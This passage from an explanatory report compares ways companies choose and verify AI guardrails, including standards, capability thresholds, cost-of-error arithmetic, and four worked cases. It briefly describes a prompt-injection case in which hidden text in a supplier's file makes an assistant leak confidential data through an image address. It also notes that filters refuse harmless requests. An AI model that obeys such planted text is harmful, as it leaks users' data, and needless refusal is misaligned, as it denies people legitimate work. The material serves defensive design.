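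The best argument for a ladder is that it puts the work in a sensible order, though it doesn't show how far up a company needs to go. The Alliance tells companies to start with governance, identity and monitoring because the rest depends on them. For example, a cascade that flags suspicious exchanges for review achieves little if nobody is assigned to review them.

### Self-assessments and adoption surveys

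Companies often assess themselves. The Alliance suggests starting with a 30-minute self-assessment, and MITRE's tool relies on the organisation's own answers. WitnessAI warns that a team from a single department almost always overrates its own area. When reviewers disagree, WitnessAI advises recording the evidence on each side instead of averaging their answers, because the disagreement often reveals the real gap.

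Adoption surveys have the same weakness, and usually nobody challenges the answers. A company with a list of forbidden phrases and one with a cascade and a probe can both truthfully say that they use guardrails, without giving the threshold, the recall or which traffic the guardrail covers. For 11 months, Anthropic's biology classifiers were off for contractors' exchanges, but the company could still have truthfully reported that it ran biology classifiers during that time.

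It also matters who answered a survey, when, and who paid for it. A head of security has a reason to report good coverage, and a vendor sponsoring a survey has a reason to ask questions that expose gaps.

Vendors' figures from live use can be just as hard to interpret. WitnessAI advertises "99.7% true positive guardrail efficacy", validated in its customers' production environments. This could be recall, in which case WitnessAI must somehow have counted the harmful exchanges its guardrail missed, or precision, which leaves those exchanges out.

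Logs and configurations are better evidence than questionnaire answers. The Alliance's companion document lists what an assessor should examine for each objective. Surveys could be more useful if they asked narrower questions, such as when the company last attacked its own deployed system and how many of those attacks succeeded.

### Verification levels for one application

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security standards, sets security levels for individual applications. Version 1.0 of its AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) has 12 chapters and assigns each of its 191 requirements to one of three levels. Level 1 applies to every AI system, including low-risk internal tools. Level 2 is for production systems, especially those that face customers or process personal data, and Level 3 is for critical infrastructure, safety-critical AI and other likely targets of sophisticated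 attacks. OWASP says most production systems should aim for at least Level 2.

A team using OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) chooses a level according to its system's risk, then checks the requirements one by one. One requirement is to change agents' credentials on a defined schedule, which an auditor can check. Another is to screen tool responses for prompt injection before the model reads them. The standard also covers kill switches and human approval for high-impact actions, according to Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, a summary from the consultancy LRQA.

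A draft from early 2026 shows in more detail how the contributors ranked guardrails. In its chapter *Model Behavior, Output Control & Safety Assurance*, Level 1 included classifiers that scan every response for hate, harassment and sexual violence, and redaction of personal data before display. Level 1 also required a user's confirmation before the model sends an email or writes a file. Another chapter, *Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance*, reserved adaptive attack tests for Level 3. It also put formal verification of safety-critical components at Level 3, "where the model architecture supports them".

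These requirements may have been dropped. A listing for a June 2026 talk at an OWASP (2026) conference described more than 400 requirements in 14 chapters, over twice as many as in version 1.0.

The draft seems to put adaptive attacks at the wrong level. A customer-service agent could meet Level 2 after tests that used only known attacks, even though Nasr and colleagues showed that such tests prove little. Formal verification fits Level 3 better, but the exception for unsuitable architectures would probably exempt most large language models.

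OWASP also publishes top-ten lists that raise awareness of the leading risks, while AISVS provides detailed controls against them. In September 2026, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) released a new top ten for applications built on language models, along with an Agent Control Standard for securing agents.

### Government and industry guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has two relevant projects. The first, the Cyber AI Profile, helps an organisation assess itself by comparing its current security practices with a reference to find gaps. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) wrote the preliminary draft, which was open for comment until January 30, 2026. According to NIST, it covers securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence and resisting attacks that use AI. In May 2026, a roadmap in NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026) still listed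 the final version as forthcoming.

NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* proposes separate control overlays for different types of application: language-model assistants, predictive AI, single agents and systems of several agents. An overlay is a fully specified set of security controls tailored from a general baseline. None of the proposed categories is specific to frontier guardrails.

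Sorting systems by type makes sense because an agent needs controls on its tools that a simple assistant doesn't. But an assistant that answers questions about the canteen menu can fall in the same category as one that answers questions about patients.

FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, requires systems to block or sanitise any input in which a check finds prompt injection or sensitive data. The same rule applies at every level of confidentiality, from public data to the most restricted.

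HITRUST, which certifies companies' information security, is more flexible about advanced techniques. It requires companies to review at least every six months whether the models they produce need extra protection, and to document the review. One of its examples is randomized smoothing, which classifies many slightly altered copies of an input and can give a provable bound. Companies have to adopt only the measures they find necessary. This answers the objection about maturity ladders well, although a company could save money by deciding that it needs no extra protection.

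For companies that want proofs, ISO (2023) has a standard for applying formal methods to neural networks. It describes a method but doesn't grade anything. Applying the method can produce a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes. They also warn that the word "guaranteed" can create security risks by raising users' expectations.

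The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Its safety and security chapter applies to providers of the most advanced models, not to companies that only build applications on them. Providers define tiers of risk, largely by what a model can do, and choose safeguards that can withstand attacks. The code's examples of safeguards include ordinary input and output filters, as well as techniques that give quantitative safety guarantees, which are still at the frontier.

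### Choosing by what the system can do

Many practitioners give every system the same baseline and add controls as the risk rises. DataRobot's *How much guardrail does your AI agent need?* describes a version in which every agent gets checks on its inputs, the text it retrieves and its final output. The company then considers what data the agent can reach, what it can change, what authority it has, how hard a mistake would be to reverse and how far a failure could spread.

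An agent that handles sensitive data or contacts people outside the company also gets checks on its tool calls, narrower permissions and detailed records. If it can move money or run code, it needs fixed rules outside the model too, and sometimes a person's approval. *From Guardrails to Governance* (Parwani, 2026) likewise recommends a check between an agent's decision and its action. A payment request can pass a filter that checks its wording even when the agent isn't allowed to make that payment.

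DataRobot is a vendor and Parwani is a head of product for AI security, so both have a commercial interest. Still, the approach is easy to audit and focuses effort where mistakes are hardest to undo. DataRobot also advises companies to reassess an agent whenever it gains a tool or permission, because its risk can change even when the model and prompt stay the same.

However, baseline guardrails also block some harmless requests. If an internal assistant receives 20,000 harmless requests a day and its filters block 1% of them, employees get 200 refusals a day.

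More seriously, this way of choosing can miss harm from the answer itself. A chatbot with no tools and no private data would fall in DataRobot's lowest tier, even if the model could explain how to make a chemical weapon. DataRobot designed the scheme for companies' own agents, and developers of frontier models need a different one.

### Choosing by a capability threshold

Frontier developers usually start from what a model could help someone do. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" capability in a field such as biology needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Anthropic applied a similar policy in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections that included Constitutional Classifiers. It did so because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed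 the relevant threshold, though it hadn't established that it had.

This approach lets a developer act before anyone is hurt, without guessing how many attackers there are. It also avoids the drawbacks of the strongest safeguards on weaker models. Opus 5, for example, has no biology fallback.

The main objection is that a threshold depends on the quality of its test, and a model may do much better with tools or prompts that the testers never tried. The developer also sets the threshold, runs many of the tests and can change the policy when it becomes inconvenient.

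Crossing a threshold doesn't determine how strong the safeguards must be, either. "Sufficient" safeguards might take a skilled tester 30 hours to break, or 3,000. These thresholds are also no use for deciding how to guard against ordinary harm, since a model far too weak to help with weapons can still send a refund to a fraudster.

### Choosing by the cost of errors

For ordinary harm, a company can compare what a guardrail saves with what it costs. Let π be the share of requests that are harmful, H the cost of a harmful request that gets through, F the cost of a false alarm, and c the cost of running the guardrail on one request. If every correct flag prevents the harm, the guardrail is worth having when

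π × recall × H > (1 − π) × false-positive rate × F + c.

Suppose one in 10,000 requests to a shop's agent is fraudulent and would cost the shop $200. A screen catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the other requests, and each false alarm costs $1 in employee time. Per 10,000 requests, the screen saves $160 on average and its false alarms cost about $100, so it is worth having if it costs less than about $60 to run, or 0.6 cents a request. With a false-positive rate of 2%, it would lose money even if it were free to run.

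Changing where the screen runs can help more than improving it. If only 5% of requests are for refunds and all the fraud is among them, the shop can check just those 500 requests. False alarms then fall from about 100 to 5, and the screen still saves $160.

The time available may rule out some guardrails. A voice assistant, for example, could probably use a small classifier but not a guardrail that has to write a long explanation.

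To do the calculation, a company must state its assumptions, which it can correct as it collects data. But attackers can make the result wrong, because recall falls once they find a way past the screen and π rises when they tell others.

It also works badly for rare catastrophes. If a developer thinks the chance that an exchange contributes to a disaster is between one in a billion and one in a trillion, the estimated benefit of a guardrail varies a thousandfold, so the calculation can justify almost any decision. A capability threshold is cruder but a better guide for such risks.

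Most companies can combine these methods. They can usually decide where to put checks by looking at what the system can do, and set the checks' thresholds by considering how serious errors would be. Capability thresholds matter mainly to the few companies that develop frontier models.

### What a company's access allows

A company's access to the model limits which guardrails it can use. The Cloud Security Alliance distinguishes companies that host a model themselves, those that use one through a cloud platform such as Bedrock or Azure, and those that call a provider's API or use AI features in other software. Normally, only companies that host the model can run an activation probe on it.

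An API customer has both the request and the answer, so it can still run its own filters, redaction and even an exchange classifier. It usually also controls the tools its agent uses and can check every call to them.

But the customer inherits the provider's guardrails, including their thresholds and mistakes. These guardrails mainly address the harms that worry the provider. A probe trained to detect weapons research won't flag a false refund claim, and it may well interrupt a customer's toxicology software. The provider can also change its guardrails at any time, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's cyber classifier in July 2026.

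Customers therefore have good reason to ask providers for evidence. Beard suggests that procurement teams refer to specific AISVS requirements when assessing vendors. They could also ask whether the safeguards cover the exact route the customer will use, and how often those safeguards flag harmless requests in the customer's field.

After signing, the customer can send the same set of harmless requests each week and count the refusals. If refusals rise from 10 to 30 in a set of 1,000, the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the provider has probably changed something.

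Few companies should host an open model just to run a probe. Hosting gives a company access to the internal activations that a probe reads, but the company must then supply every safeguard that a provider would otherwise run. Its probe may also perform very differently from published ones, since Fomin's results varied greatly between models.

### Four cases

The same questions lead to very different choices for four common kinds of system.

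| Question | Internal document assistant | Customer agent with refunds | Public frontier model | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst harm | A confidential file reaches the wrong person | Fraudulent refunds, or a leak of customers' data | Help with a weapon or a major cyberattack | A serious injury to a worker |
| Likely attacker | A curious employee, or the author of a planted document | A dishonest customer | A skilled and persistent team, perhaps with automated tools | Often nobody, since accidents need no attacker |
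| Permissions | Reads company files | Reads orders, sends email, pays refunds | Answers anyone, often with tools | Moves heavy loads near people |
| Cost of a false alarm | A few wasted minutes | A delayed refund and an annoyed customer | Lost work for scientists and security staff | Idle time, or a robot stopped in a bad place |
| Access to the model | Usually an API | Usually an API | Full | Varies, but the operator can usually limit speed and routes |
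| Most useful evidence | Tests on the company's own documents | Adaptive attacks on the whole agent | Red-teaming and live traffic | Simulated and physical trials |

The document assistant needs only baseline controls. The most important is what the Alliance calls permission-aware retrieval, which means the search step returns only files that the employee may already open. The assistant can't reveal a salary file to the wrong person if the file never reaches the model. A classifier trying to recognise confidential answers would sometimes fail, and it would still need each employee's access permissions.

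Documents from outside the company are a separate risk. A supplier's file could contain hidden text that makes the assistant put confidential data into the web address of an image. When the application loads the image, the request sends that data to the attacker. Level 2 of the AISVS draft included stopping the application from loading outside content automatically, a simple defence that works even if the injection screen misses the hidden text.

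The company also needs to learn about failures. RAND's list of security controls includes a clear way to report harmful outputs and a bug bounty for jailbreaks. An internal assistant with a few hundred users probably needs only the reporting channel. If the company later lets the assistant send email, it moves up a tier in DataRobot's scheme, and the company should check each message before it goes out.

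The refund agent needs fixed limits before a better classifier. Suppose ordinary code allows refunds only to the original payment card, up to $50 each and $2,000 a day in total, and sends anything larger to an employee. Even if every attack gets past the injection screen, the shop can lose at most $2,000 a day in automatic refunds. The screen is still useful because it can reduce that loss and alert staff to an attack.

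A formally verified rule checker such as LeanGuard is the most relevant frontier option for this agent. With four or five rules, well-tested ordinary code is probably enough, but a company with hundreds of interacting rules would benefit more from a proof. In either case, the shop should pay people to try to get refunds they aren't owed, and let them revise their attempts after each failure. The daily limit also makes it safer to start with a lenient threshold and adjust it as evidence comes in.

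Of these systems, only the public frontier model justifies most of the frontier tier. Its developer can access the model's internal activations and has enough traffic for a cascade to save a lot of computing. Its attackers may spend weeks on one jailbreak. An exchange classifier with a probe as its first stage has the best published evidence for this use, although nearly all of that evidence comes from Anthropic.

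With 100 million harmless requests a day, even a 0.05% false-positive rate would interrupt 50,000 of them, so fallback and special access for verified professionals are worth the added complexity. The developer should also test the system with both human and automated attackers before release.

A company that offers a public chatbot through another provider's API can instead rely mostly on the provider's classifiers to guard against weapons research, once it has checked that they cover its traffic. It can then concentrate on the risks its own product adds.

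The warehouse robot can injure someone even without an attacker, so protection should start with its movement. A robot that travels at 1.5 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs about 1.1 metres to stop. Halving its speed near people cuts that distance to about 0.3 metres. No text filter could help as much. The robot also needs a runtime monitor with a verified backup controller, and a safe place to stop, away from fire exits.

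Whether a warehouse robot needs a plan checker like RoboGuard depends on how it gets its orders. If a scheduling program sends it from shelf to shelf, there may be no language model to jailbreak. If workers can give it spoken instructions, a plan checker is worth adding, with rules written for that warehouse.

AISVS recommends Level 3 for safety-critical AI, but AISVS is a security standard. The company must also meet the safety standards for industrial machines. Before the robot works near people, the company should test it in simulation with some people missing from its map, to check whether the motion monitor still stops the robot in time.
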